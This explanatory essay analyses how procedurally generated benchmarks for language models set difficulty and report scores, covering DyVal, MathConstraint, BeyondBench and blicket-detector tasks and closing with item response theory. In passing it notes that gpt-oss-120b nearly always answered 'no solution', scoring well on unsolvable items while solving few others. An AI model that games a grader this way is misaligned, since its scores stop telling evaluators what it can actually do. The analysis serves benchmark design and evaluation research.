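Each instance of DyVal's arithmetic task is a tree whose leaves hold numbers from 1 to 10 and whose other nodes each apply an operation to the nodes below them. The description function writes a sentence for each node, such as "The value of A is 5", and then adds a question about the value at the top. The program computes the right answer by working upward from the leaves. Making the tree deeper lengthens the chain of steps, and making it wider adds more values at each step. Describing the nodes in a random order makes the problem harder to follow without changing the arithmetic.

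Zhu and colleagues also worked out how likely it is that two random trees are identical. With k operations, n possible leaf values, depth d and width w, the number of different trees is

N = k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) · n^(w^(d−1))

The hardest of DyVal's four levels used trees of depth 4 and width 2, which have seven operations and eight leaves. With six types of operation and ten values to choose from, there are 6⁷ × 10⁸, or about 28 trillion, possible problems. At the easiest level, with a depth of 2, each tree is a single operation on two numbers, so there are only 600. Random generation therefore protects much better against memorisation at hard settings than at easy ones.

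In these tests of 2023 models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored close together at the easiest level and clearly apart at the hardest, which is the pattern that supporters of adjustable tasks hope for. Four smaller models scored zero on every task, although three of them had reported large gains on existing benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of contamination or poor training data. But one of the tasks has only true or false answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A zero there suggests that the models failed to put their answers in a format the verifier could read.

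### Four requirements for a test that lasts

*NPHardEval* (2023) based its difficulty on the theory of computational complexity, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. It had nine tasks at ten levels each, for a total of 900 questions, which its developers planned to replace every month. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, went further and set out four requirements for a benchmark that would never wear out:

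- Complexity: the generator can always produce harder items, so better models do not exhaust the test.
- Instances: it can produce any number of new items at each setting, so models cannot memorise them.
- Oversight: a program can check answers quickly, however hard the item.
- Coverage: the problems are relevant to practical work and not limited to one kind of puzzle.

Expert-written tests have trouble meeting the first three requirements, as the labour behind FrontierMath's fourth tier and First Proof showed. If a generator meets all four, its designers write the program once, and each later round takes little more work than running the models.

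Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems because they are hard to solve but quick to check. For a problem in the class NP, the time needed to check a proposed solution grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, but nobody knows such a method.

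Easier problems, such as sorting a list, would be a poor choice because a model that can run code could use a known algorithm. Some harder problems are difficult to mark. To check that a delivery route is the shortest possible, the verifier might have to solve the whole problem, whereas it can check that a route is under 300 kilometres by adding up the distances.

The benchmark has 25 such problems, and its generator guarantees that every instance has at least one solution. The model has to produce a solution, since a yes-or-no question would reward guessing. For 3SAT the ten levels run as follows (some omitted):

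| Level | Variables | Clauses | Chance that a random guess works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | about 51% |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | about 13% |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | about 2% |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | about 1 in 44,000 |

Random values satisfy a three-variable clause seven times out of eight, so the chance of satisfying m clauses is roughly (7/8)^m, which gives the last column. At level 10, guessing is hopeless for a model that works in text, but a short program could make 44,000 guesses in a moment. NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with size, so it tells us little about an instance with 80 variables. No known tool efficiently solves every large instance, and Yang and colleagues argue that tools therefore would not defeat the benchmark. But they did not test models with tools, and the published 3SAT levels are far too small for the argument to apply.

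People first set the levels by choosing parameters from their knowledge of each problem. They then used model results to order settings that are hard to rank by eye, such as five variables with four clauses and four variables with five clauses, and to keep the range from being too easy or too hard. Success rates should be above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10.

Yang and colleagues deny that this is circular, because the models did not determine what makes a problem hard. But it affects how to read their main result, that advanced models score below 10% on the benchmark, because the researchers chose level 10 partly to produce such low scores.

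The test covered ten models from early 2025, using 12 of the problems and 90 instances per level. On 3SAT, most of the models available through online services scored at least 80% at the first level and nearly zero at the last. DeepSeek-R1's score declined most slowly but still ended at 15% or less. The intermediate levels therefore distinguished between the models.

The shortest common superstring problem, in which a model has to find a short string that contains all the given ones, was an exception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved more than half of the level-10 instances. The prompts were more than 50,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the model's skill with long texts. Raising the difficulty setting had made the problem longer as well as harder, so the ranking partly reflected how well models handle long texts.

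Of the four requirements, coverage is the least well met in practice. The paper cites delivery companies that route tens of thousands of vehicles, but its hardest travelling-salesman instances have 40 cities. In theory, any NP problem can be translated into any NP-complete one, although the authors warn that translation into 3SAT loses the structure that makes a practical problem tractable. Success on a range of small puzzles may still reflect a useful general skill, but showing this requires separate evidence.

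### A refresh with the same models

A stronger test of the idea is to give the same models an easier and a harder set of problems from one generator. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with problems in which the model must find an arrangement that meets many conditions at once. One type involves dividing golfers into groups for several weeks so that no two play together twice, and others involve colouring a network or placing queens on a chessboard. The model must either give a valid arrangement or correctly state that none exists.

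For each item, the generator samples settings, translates the problem into a form a solver can read, and runs the solver to find the answer. The program discards any item the solver has not finished after an hour, so the benchmark cannot include problems that are too hard for its own solver. The NP-complete challenge avoids this limit by building a solution into each item, but this means it has no unsolvable items.

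The verifier checks an arrangement by fixing the model's values in the original problem and running the solver again. Part of the software for graph problems rejected some valid graphs because they were not in its standard form, so Pati and colleagues bypassed that part. A fault like this can invalidate every item of a given type, while a wrong answer in an expert's key invalidates only one question.

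The easier set has 266 items and the harder one has 329. Pati and colleagues tested twelve models and treated six as their "frontier" group. The table shows the percentage of items those six solved.

| Model | Easier set | Harder set | Harder set with tools | With tools, cut to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6 | 66.9 | 80.9 | 63.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0 | 58.1 | 66.6 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 51.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
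| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 42.6 | 77.5 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6 | 24.9 | 62.3 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 | 18.5 | 70.5 | 33.7 |

The refresh spread the scores out again. On the easier set, the first four models in the table are within 3.4 points of each other, about one standard error of the difference. On the harder set, they are 24.3 points apart, more than six standard errors. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, calculated from the five best of all twelve models, falls from 0.86 on the easier set to 0.10 on the harder one.

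Some of that spread depends on how the benchmark treats unsolvable problems, which make up 30.7% of the harder set. For these problems, the verifier can only check whether the model said that no solution exists, not whether it had a good reason. A model that always gave that answer would score 30.7%.

The open model gpt-oss-120b came close to doing so, scoring 95% on unsolvable items and 15% on solvable ones. Grok 4.20 ranked second because it got 93% of the unsolvable items right. On solvable problems it scored 43%, slightly below Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

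### What tools change

Pati and colleagues then let the models write and run Python code, with general-purpose solvers available, for up to eight rounds per item. The average score of the six frontier models rose from 43.8% to 71.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52 points and moved from eleventh place among the twelve models to fourth, while Grok 4.20 dropped from second to fifth. Outside the frontier group, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained less than two points and gpt-oss-120b lost three.

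A plausible explanation for Sonnet's gain is that tools let it leave the search to a program. Without them, it judged correctly in 72% of cases whether a solution existed, but it could seldom construct one. It also ran without extended reasoning, whereas GPT-5.5, for example, had a high reasoning setting. For GPT-5.5, tools also nearly halved the cost, from 28 to 15 cents per item, because short programs replaced long stretches of reasoning.

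The score with tools measures a different mix of skills, because the model has to translate a description into code, choose a method and correct its mistakes before the rounds run out. Tool access also leaves less room for improvement. On the easier set, the five best models with tools scored between 89.5% and 91.7%, and the saturation index was 0.95.

The number of rounds also affects scores. Pati and colleagues estimated the effect of a smaller budget by rescoring the recorded runs, counting only correct answers given within four rounds. Sonnet's score fell from 70.5% to 33.7%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 80.9% to 63.2%.

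These estimates are conservative because nobody told the models how many rounds they had. A model told it had only four might have skipped some exploratory steps. Still, a benchmark that reports a single score with tools leaves out the effect of the number of rounds allowed, which can matter as much as problem difficulty.

### How the admission rule affects the scores

Pati and colleagues kept an item in the harder set only if at least one of the six frontier models failed it, so the set is not a random sample of what the generator produced. They reason that items all six models solve cannot help tell those models apart.

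That is correct, but the rule also widens the gaps between percentage scores. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 items, of which one model solves 900 and another 800, and all six models solve the same 600. After the program removes those 600, the two models have solved 300 and 200 of the remaining 400. Their scores have gone from 90% and 80% to 75% and 50%. The gap is now 25 points instead of 10, yet the difference between the models is still the same 100 items. In general, if the six all solve a share f of the candidates, a model's score changes from a to

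(a − f)/(1 − f)

Filtering out questions that every model answers correctly makes a benchmark cheaper to run, but it does not make the remaining questions harder or reveal new differences between the models.

In principle, this effect could account for much of the drop between the two sets. If all six models had solved the same 65% of the easier set and those items were removed, GPT-5.5 would score 65% on the remaining items, Grok 57%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55% and Flash-Lite 22%. These four scores are within about three points of the models' actual scores on the harder set. The two Claude models would score 58% and 29%, much higher than their actual scores.

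The harder set illustrates this because its items are new. They were also harder for the solver, whose median time rose from 0.20 to 2.52 seconds. But the published scores do not show how much of the drop came from the new settings and how much from the filter. Scoring the six models on unfiltered items from the new settings would separate the two effects.

The rule can also put the six models at a disadvantage against all others. Suppose every model solves each item in a set 95% of the time, and the models' errors are independent. On about 26% of these items, at least one of the six will fail, and only those items get into the benchmark. If the run that admits an item also counts toward the score, each of the six will score about 81% on the admitted items. An equally good model outside the group will score 95%, because its errors did not affect which items were selected.

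Pati and colleagues acknowledge that later models stand in a "slightly different relationship" to the benchmark. Rerunning the six models on the chosen items would remove this particular bias.

The rule also does not ensure that items are hard for the best models, because it admits an item even if only the weakest model fails it. Sonnet failed more than 80% of the harder set, so its failures alone would have admitted most of the items.

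Two other changes make it difficult to treat the refresh as only an increase in a difficulty setting. The first is the mix of problems. Of the 329 harder items, 139 belong to 18 problem types that do not appear in the easier set. The share of graph-construction problems, on which models do comparatively well, fell from 59% to 31%. Reweighting the easier set to match the 31% share lowers the six-model average from 81.7% to 73.0%, which is almost a quarter of the total drop to 43.8%.

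The second is that many answers were cut off before they finished. The nominal output limit was 16,384 tokens, and cut-off answers made up 128 of Opus's 189 failures without tools. Of the 201 answers Opus completed, 70% were correct, compared with 58% for Grok, which had only one answer cut off. The items Opus didn't finish were probably harder than average, so 70% overstates its accuracy. But the limit evidently did not apply equally to every model, since Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 52,000 tokens per item.

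### Generated tests on a large scale

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks in three suites. The easy suite covers arithmetic and counting, the medium suite covers number sequences, and the hard suite includes Sudoku, graph colouring and logic puzzles. The paper tested 101 models, far more than the other benchmarks here did.

The harder tasks separated models that the easier ones could not. GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b both scored 93.3% on the easy suite, but 41.4% and 59.4% on the hard one. Because the suites contain different tasks, this shows the value of a wide range of difficulty more than the effect of increasing one parameter. On some tasks in the hard suite, such as word puzzles in which letters stand for digits, accuracy even rose as the problems got larger.

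According to Srivastava and colleagues, each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, so even a training set with 10¹² examples would have less than a one in a thousand chance of containing a particular test item. This protects well against exact copies, but the count includes versions that differ only in their labels. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the pegs can be labeled with any letters, which gives 15,600 versions of the same puzzle when there are three pegs. A model can also learn the general method from other instances, which Srivastava and colleagues consider a legitimate skill.

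BeyondBench also has a rule for problems whose answers are too long to write out. Moving n disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 12 tokens per move, the answer takes about 3,060 tokens for 8 disks and 12,280 for 10. A model with a short output limit would fail the larger puzzle even if it could compute every move correctly.

The program estimates in advance how long the answer must be. If the estimate exceeds 85% of the model's limit, the program reduces the size of the problem by a fifth and repeats this until the answer fits. It leaves out items whose shortest answer would still be too long.

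The rule prevents an obvious error, but two models with different output limits may face problems of different sizes, in which case their scores are not directly comparable. It also leaves little room for reasoning, which is often much longer than the answer. MathConstraint's answers are short lists of numbers, but the reasoning before them ran over the limit. The same thing happened to the open model QwQ-32B in the NP-complete challenge, where it often ran out of space before giving any answer.

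*BeyondBench*, in the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, reports that without tools, overall accuracy falls by 16.8% for GPT-5 and 44.0% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The GPT-5 models' scores on the main leaderboard include tool use, so GPT-5's ten-point lead over OpenAI's earlier o3 model on the hard suite may be partly due to tools.

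These benchmarks all show that a generator can separate models whose scores had converged. They also rest on the assumption that the new differences are meaningful, but even large differences may not be. Asking models to copy increasingly long strings of random digits would also spread out their scores, but would reveal little about their reasoning. On the same 329 MathConstraint items, Claude Opus 4.7 trails Grok 4.20 by 15.5 points without tools and leads it by 10.9 points with them. Even if no answers had been cut off, someone choosing between the two would still have to decide whether calling a solver is part of the skill being tested or a way to avoid using it.

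## A worked case: object count, rule complexity and switch point

The effect of each generator setting is easier to see in a smaller task. In the Extended Blicket Benchmark, a model experiments with a device that lights up according to a hidden rule about which objects are on it, and then has to state the rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a benchmark that can keep up with improving models, because researchers can add objects, make the rule more complex or move the point at which the rule changes without warning. The task is simple enough that researchers can count every possible rule and work out how many experiments a careful person would need.

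### The blicket detector

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about cause and effect. A child puts blocks on a machine, which lights up when the right ones are on it. Researchers call those blocks "blickets", an invented word that gives the child no clue about which blocks they are. Later studies also varied the kind of rule. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket turns the machine on. Under a conjunctive rule, all the blickets have to be on it together.

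In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) built an online version with three objects and let 85 children aged four and five explore it at a science museum. On average, the children turned the machine on within half a minute but kept experimenting for about three minutes. They tried between 3.7 and 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, depending on the condition. They often placed the same objects on the machine in a different order, although order made no difference.

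Alderete and colleagues at Amigo AI turned the detector into a text game for language models. On each turn, the model places or removes one object, named by a letter, and learns whether the detector is active. It can submit an answer at any time. The answer is correct only if it names exactly the right blickets and the right type of rule. The instructions describe both types but do not mention that a rule might change.

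In the benchmark's main condition, the rule does change. The detector starts with a conjunctive rule, such as A and B together, and after N activations it switches silently to another rule, such as C alone. A short episode with N = 3 could run as follows, if every action that leaves the detector lit counts as an activation:

| Action | Objects on the detector | Result | Activations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
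| 1. Place A | A | off | 0 |
| 2. Place B | A, B | on | 1 |
| 3. Remove A | B | off | 1 |
| 4. Place A | A, B | on | 2 |
| 5. Place C | A, B, C | on | 3 (rule changes to C alone) |
| 6. Remove C | A, B | off | 3 |
| 7. Remove A | B | off | 3 |
| 8. Remove B | none | off | 3 |
| 9. Place C | C | on | 4 |

The first three actions settle the original rule. Neither A nor B works alone, but they work together, so the rule must be conjunctive with A and B as its blickets. The instructions describe two types of rule, and neither leaves any other possibility, although Alderete and colleagues write that an agent in this position must still test the other objects. An agent that keeps checking until the fifth action and then answers "A and B" is wrong, because the rule has just changed. The sixth action gives the first evidence against the old rule. The ninth shows that C works alone, and the agent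 still has to check D and E after that.

The researchers compared three agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain agent had only the task description. The staged agent also had a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, review the hypotheses and verify the answer. The monitored agent had the same plan plus a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that checked for evidence the plan did not cover. When this monitor flagged a reliable rule as no longer working, the software added a stage to the plan and sent the agent a message that the rule appeared to have changed.

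### Object count

Alderete and colleagues started with three objects, the usual number in blicket studies. Every agent solved the standard tasks, in which the rule stays the same, so the researchers moved to five objects, two of them blickets. The agents still solved every standard episode.

The set of possible rules had grown considerably. With k objects, there are 2^k − 1 ways to choose at least one blicket, and each choice can go with either type of rule. When there is only one blicket, "any blicket" and "all blickets" mean the same thing, so k of these rules are duplicates. The number of distinct rules is therefore

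R(k) = 2(2^k − 1) − k

which gives 11 rules for three objects, 57 for five and 2,036 for ten.

An experimenter can find the correct rule without testing each one separately. They can put all k objects on the detector, which lights up, and then take each one off in turn and put it back. If the light goes out when certain objects are missing, those objects are the blickets and all of them are necessary. If it stays on whichever object is missing, the rule is disjunctive with at least two blickets, and testing each object alone identifies them. The procedure takes one test with all the objects, k tests with one object missing and at most k tests of single objects, for a maximum of 2k + 1.

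| Objects | Possible rules | Minimum tests for any method, in the worst case | Maximum tests for this procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 57 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 2,036 | 11 | 21 |

Each test has two possible results, so t tests can distinguish at most 2^t rules, which sets the minimum number of tests. Going from five objects to ten multiplies the number of rules by 36 but less than doubles the number of tests. Because the agent moves only one object at a time, the procedure takes up to 6k − 3 actions for k objects, or 27 for five and 57 for ten. The benchmark allows 75 actions in its main condition, so the procedure would fit even with ten objects if the rule stayed the same.

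An agent can try every combination of five objects within 75 actions, although Alderete and colleagues describe that budget as too small. There are only 31 combinations with at least one object, and an agent that changes one object at a time in the right order can visit them all in 31 actions, so it could do this twice within the budget. A larger search space can still make the task harder for a model that experiments badly or loses track of its results, but the number of possible rules is a poor measure of how hard the task has to be.

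### Switch point

A rule change makes the task harder because earlier evidence becomes misleading. An agent encounters this problem only if it tests for long enough, so Alderete and colleagues sort episodes by the number of activations before the agent answers.

| Activations before the answer | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than N | The rule has not changed | Right, according to the researchers, in every case |
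| Exactly N | The last activation changed the rule, and the agent answered from the old evidence | Wrong |
| More than N | The rule changed and the agent kept testing | Depends on whether it found the new rule |

An episode with exactly N activations is always marked wrong, even if the agent reasoned perfectly from everything it saw, because the program checks the answer against the new rule. Alderete and colleagues call such an episode a structural trap. They call episodes with more than N activations "reasoning-eligible", and an agent's eligible accuracy is the share of those it gets right. Raw accuracy covers all episodes.

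When the new rule was easy, which agent looked best depended on N. The N = 3 figures combine three runs with 110 episodes per agent, and the N = 5 figures come from 50 episodes per agent.

| Agent | Raw accuracy, N = 3 | Exactly N activations, N = 3 | Raw accuracy, N = 5 | Exactly N activations, N = 5 | Answered before the change, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.3% | 10.9% | 100% | 0% | 94% |
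| Staged | 77.3% | 21.8% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Monitored | 89.1% | 9.1% | 84% | 16% | 46% |

At N = 5, the plain agent scored 100% because it almost always answered before the rule changed. The monitored agent tested for longer and submitted at the wrong moment eight times. The 16-point gap between them is too large to put down to chance (p = 0.006, Fisher's exact test), but it doesn't reflect how well they handled the new rule. All three agents solved every eligible episode, although the plain agent had only three and the staged agent four.

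Raising N therefore made the problem no harder for the agents, since it mostly gave them the old problem with a stable rule, which they could already solve. In another run with N set to 5, 7 and 9, the plain agent seldom went beyond about four activations.

An ideal reasoner that trusted the instructions would be even less likely to encounter the rule change. It could test single objects and then pairs, and the first pair to light the detector would identify the original rule after a single activation. It would score 100% on raw accuracy at N = 3 and have no eligible episodes. The benchmark thus measures adaptation only in agents that keep testing after they have enough evidence. Continuing to test may be sensible when rules can change, but the instructions give an agent no reason to do so.

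Eligible accuracy removes the trap from the score but has other problems. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted it after noticing the trap in an early run. They then applied it to all their runs. More importantly, each agent's behaviour determines which of its episodes count. The plain agent's eligible episodes will be an unfavourable sample of its work if it keeps testing mainly when it is confused, and a favourable one if it does so mainly when it is being thorough.

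The classification also depends on the number of activations rather than the evidence an agent has seen. In the sample episode, an agent that answered "A and B" after the sixth action would still have exactly three activations, even though it had just seen A and B fail. Its answer would be an error of reasoning but would be classified as falling into the trap. Alderete and colleagues report that the staged agent submitted its answer immediately after the switch, so such cases may be rare.

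### Rule complexity

With the easy rule (C alone), eligible accuracy at N = 3 was 97.5% for the plain agent, 98.7% for the staged agent and 97.9% for the monitored agent. Five objects can be combined in 31 ways, and 16 of those combinations contain C, so an agent soon finds one that works. Only eight contain a given pair of objects, and four contain a given set of three.

Another flaw is that the benchmark classes the easy rule as disjunctive, although no experiment can tell a disjunctive rule from a conjunctive one when there is only one blicket. The high scores suggest this did little harm, perhaps because "any single blicket is enough" is the more natural description.

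In a pilot of 120 episodes, the researchers tried harder rules in which two or three objects all had to be present. Only the rule with three, C, D and E together, brought the plain agent clearly below the ceiling. They then ran 50 episodes per agent with that rule:

| Agent | Answered before the change (right) | Exactly N activations (wrong) | Eligible and right | Eligible and wrong | Raw accuracy | Eligible accuracy |
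|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 | 70% | 73.3% |
| Staged | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 | 68% | 93.9% |
| Monitored | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 90% | 95.3% |

With the more complex rule, the plain and staged agents differed in eligible accuracy, a difference that did not show up with the easy one. The evidence for it is fairly thin, because the p-value is 0.038 and one more right answer from the plain agent would have raised it to about 0.07.

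In all eight of its wrong eligible episodes, the plain agent named all five objects as blickets. Putting all five on the detector does turn it on, but removing A or B would have shown that the removed object was unnecessary. The procedure for stable rules needs only six tests to find C, D and E once the change is over. The plain agent failed because it stopped before checking which objects it could do without, not because there were too many possible rules. A plan that told it to test combinations and verify its answer removed most of the problem.

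Alderete and colleagues attribute 94% of the total gain in eligible accuracy to the plan and 6% to the monitor. They separately credit the monitor with cutting the share of episodes in the trap from 28% to 6%. The 94% to 6% split depends on excluding every episode in which the agent stopped early. Across all 50 episodes, the plain agent found the new rule in 44%, the staged agent in 62% and the monitored agent in 82%. By this measure, the monitor contributed slightly more than the plan. The measure is strict because it ignores correct answers before the change, but it includes every episode regardless of how the agent behaved.

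A far more complex rule than these could assign "on" or "off" arbitrarily and separately to each of the 32 possible states of a five-object detector, including the empty one. An agent would then have to test every state, and with ten objects there would be 1,024. How much testing an expert needs therefore depends much more on the type of rule than on the number of objects. However, a long list of arbitrary results would test record-keeping more than insight into causes.

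### Step budget, chance and placement order

The action budget also looks like a difficulty parameter, but cutting it seems to have affected when the monitored agent stopped more than how well it reasoned. With the hard rule, the researchers reduced the budget from 75 actions to 50 and ran 25 episodes each for the plain and monitored agents. Eligible accuracy went from 73.3% to 80.0% for the plain agent and from 95.3% to 90.0% for the monitored one, and neither change was statistically significant. The monitored agent's raw accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, partly because it answered at exactly N activations in 16% of episodes instead of 6%.

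In a further condition, the right pair of objects turns the detector on only 70% of the time, so one failure does not rule a pair out. All three agents scored between 73% and 77% on 30 episodes each. The monitor detected the randomness in 77% of the episodes, but this did not help the agent find the answer. Repeating a test would have helped, since the right pair has only a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of failing three times in a row.

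The order-sensitive condition requires the agent to place the blickets in a particular order, such as A before B. In an early run with five objects, all the agents scored near the maximum. In a later run with four objects and 100 actions, the plain agent solved 20% of episodes and the monitored agent 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 30 episodes each. Alderete and colleagues conclude that the condition is trivial with few objects and intractable with more, and that no stable range in between separates the agents.

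The version with more objects was the easy one, so object count cannot explain the difference in difficulty. Something else must have changed between the runs, but the paper does not identify it. The later version is also not obviously intractable. If two of the four objects are blickets, as in the paper's example, there are 12 ordered pairs to try. Placing and removing both objects for each pair takes 48 actions, less than half the budget.

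Longer budgets did not help predictably either. When the researchers tried budgets of 75, 100 and 125 actions, the monitored agent's advantage reversed at 125, which they attribute to the monitor making the agent settle on an answer too early. For this condition, the researchers could not reliably set the difficulty by changing the number of objects or actions.

### The claim to resist saturation

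Alderete and colleagues write that the benchmark's difficulty hierarchy resists saturation, and that researchers can adjust its settings to "stay ahead of rapidly improving models". Their best evidence is the drop in the plain agent's eligible accuracy from 97.5% with the easy rule to 73.3% with the hard one.

But the study tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it shows only that the hard rule can separate scaffolds around that model. To show that the benchmark resists saturation, the researchers would need several models that score alike at an easy setting and differ at a harder one, as Pati and colleagues found with MathConstraint. The paper lists tests of other models as future work.

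Even the difference between scaffolds is hard to generalise from. The researchers developed the agents and the benchmark together over more than eleven runs, and three of the monitor's four triggers correspond to the benchmark's three special conditions. When the trigger for a changed rule fires, the agent receives a message that states what it is supposed to discover. The researchers acknowledge that the scaffold may fit this benchmark too closely, but note that the same tuning did not improve results in the conditions with chance and placement order, which suggests that tuning alone could not produce a gain everywhere.

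The hardest setting they report also leaves little room for improvement. The monitored agent, using a model from 2025, got only two of its 43 eligible episodes wrong. Its accuracy on eligible episodes was 97.9% with the easy rule and 95.3% with the hard one. That drop is well within chance, so the difficulty hierarchy holds for the plain agent but not clearly for this one. The researchers could add more objects, but a model that has learned to remove objects one at a time would need only a few more tests.

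Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 30 eligible episodes, the plain agent's 73.3% has a standard error of about 8 points. Larger samples would have been affordable. The main series of 1,085 episodes cost about $807, or 74 cents each, so 500 episodes would have cost around $370.

The main condition relies on the rule change being a surprise, which may not last either. A model that knows from earlier episodes that rules can change has a reason to keep testing, even if the objects have new names. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of generated tasks for training models by reinforcement learning, already includes simpler blicket problems. In these, the model runs no experiments and only predicts a result from a list of earlier results.

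### Related tests from 2026

Other researchers have shown that a blicket task can separate models, even with a stable rule. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave six models a detector with four objects, two of them blickets. Each model had 24 trials with each type of rule:

| Model | Conjunctive trials solved | Disjunctive trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 | 24 |
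| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 18 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 | 11 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner both had perfect scores on disjunctive rules, but their scores on conjunctive rules differed by 14 trials. Changing only the type of rule therefore separated two models that had tied, which is what supporters of adjustable tasks want. The 24 trials were four repetitions of six distinct problems, so the effective sample is smaller than 24, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Adults also found conjunctive rules harder, solving 34 of 51 conjunctive problems and 48 of 51 disjunctive ones.

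Difficulty also depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard conjunctive episode with five objects, while most of these models struggled with four. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Alderete and colleagues named both types of rule at the start, whereas the adults in the other study learned of them only after exploring.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the object count. Its 192 episodes had four or eight objects, two or three blickets, and a third type of rule in which exactly one blicket had to be on the detector. With the standard prompt, success ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 80% for the best. A prompt that encouraged models to test the opposite of their current idea raised the highest score to 86%, which fits the view that experimental habits matter a great deal. But the paper does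 not report results separately for four and eight objects, so it does not show how the extra objects affected success.

Their scoring was also generous. The model guessed after each of 45 tests, and an episode counted as solved if any guess was right. Four objects allow only 37 distinct rules of the three types, so a model could in principle succeed by trying each one.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s to measure mental flexibility, also changes its rule without telling the person being tested. The person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and uses feedback of "correct" or "incorrect" to work out the current rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted the test for language models and changed the rule after five correct answers in a row. A harder setting added background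 colour as a fourth possible rule. On the text version, the best of the ten models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants, so strong models can notice a changed rule.

This design avoids a problem with the blicket benchmark, where a model can submit its final answer before the rule changes. Here the model has to keep sorting until it has completed every rule or run out of guesses.

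Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, solved the problem in another way. An agent had to choose between groups of tools that did the same job, and the group that worked changed silently after fixed numbers of turns. The timing did not depend on the agent's successes, and a control version in which nothing changed at the same point showed how the agent would have done otherwise. With 16 runs per model, the share of turns completed was:

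| Model | Same tools kept working | A previously unreliable group became the working one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5's score fell by about 11 points after the change, and the other three models' scores fell by between 28 and 41. Two of the models scored within two points of each other before the change and 27 points apart after it. GPT-5.5 did well partly by calling several groups of tools at once, which counted as success as long as one of them worked. On Ye's stricter measure, the share of calls that went to the working group, it scored only 25% after the change, below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 40%.

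## Does raising a parameter make a task steadily harder?

An adjustable benchmark works only if its settings change difficulty predictably. When a tester adds objects or makes a rule more complex, every model's success rate should fall, and it should fall gradually enough that some settings lie between those where every model succeeds and those where every model fails. Exam designers have a simple mathematical model of this ideal, which also shows how much a badly chosen setting weakens the test.

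### The response curve

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and professional exams, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. In its simplest version, the probability of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 98% of the time if it is four units above. Plotting the probability of success against the difference between ability and difficulty gives an S-shaped response curve, which is steepest in the middle and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

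Suppose two models have abilities of 1.0 and 1.5. The last column of the table gives the number of items each must attempt before the expected gap between them reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Item difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 | about 2,240 |
| −1 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 | about 360 |
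| 1.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 | about 120 |
| 3.5 | 7.6% | 11.9% | 4.3 | about 360 |
| 5.5 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7 | about 2,240 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but detecting it takes almost 20 times as many attempts with very easy items as with items of medium difficulty. Very hard items take just as many as very easy ones. Even 120 items would detect the difference only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 250 items.

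In this model, an item gives p(1 − p) information about ability, where p is the probability of success. This peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to only 0.018 at 98%, so one item at 50% gives as much information as about 14 items at 98%. The discrimination window therefore has a best point. Both models' success rates lie between 10% and 90% at difficulties from about −0.7 to 3.2, but near either end of that range the comparison takes about 280 items instead of 120.

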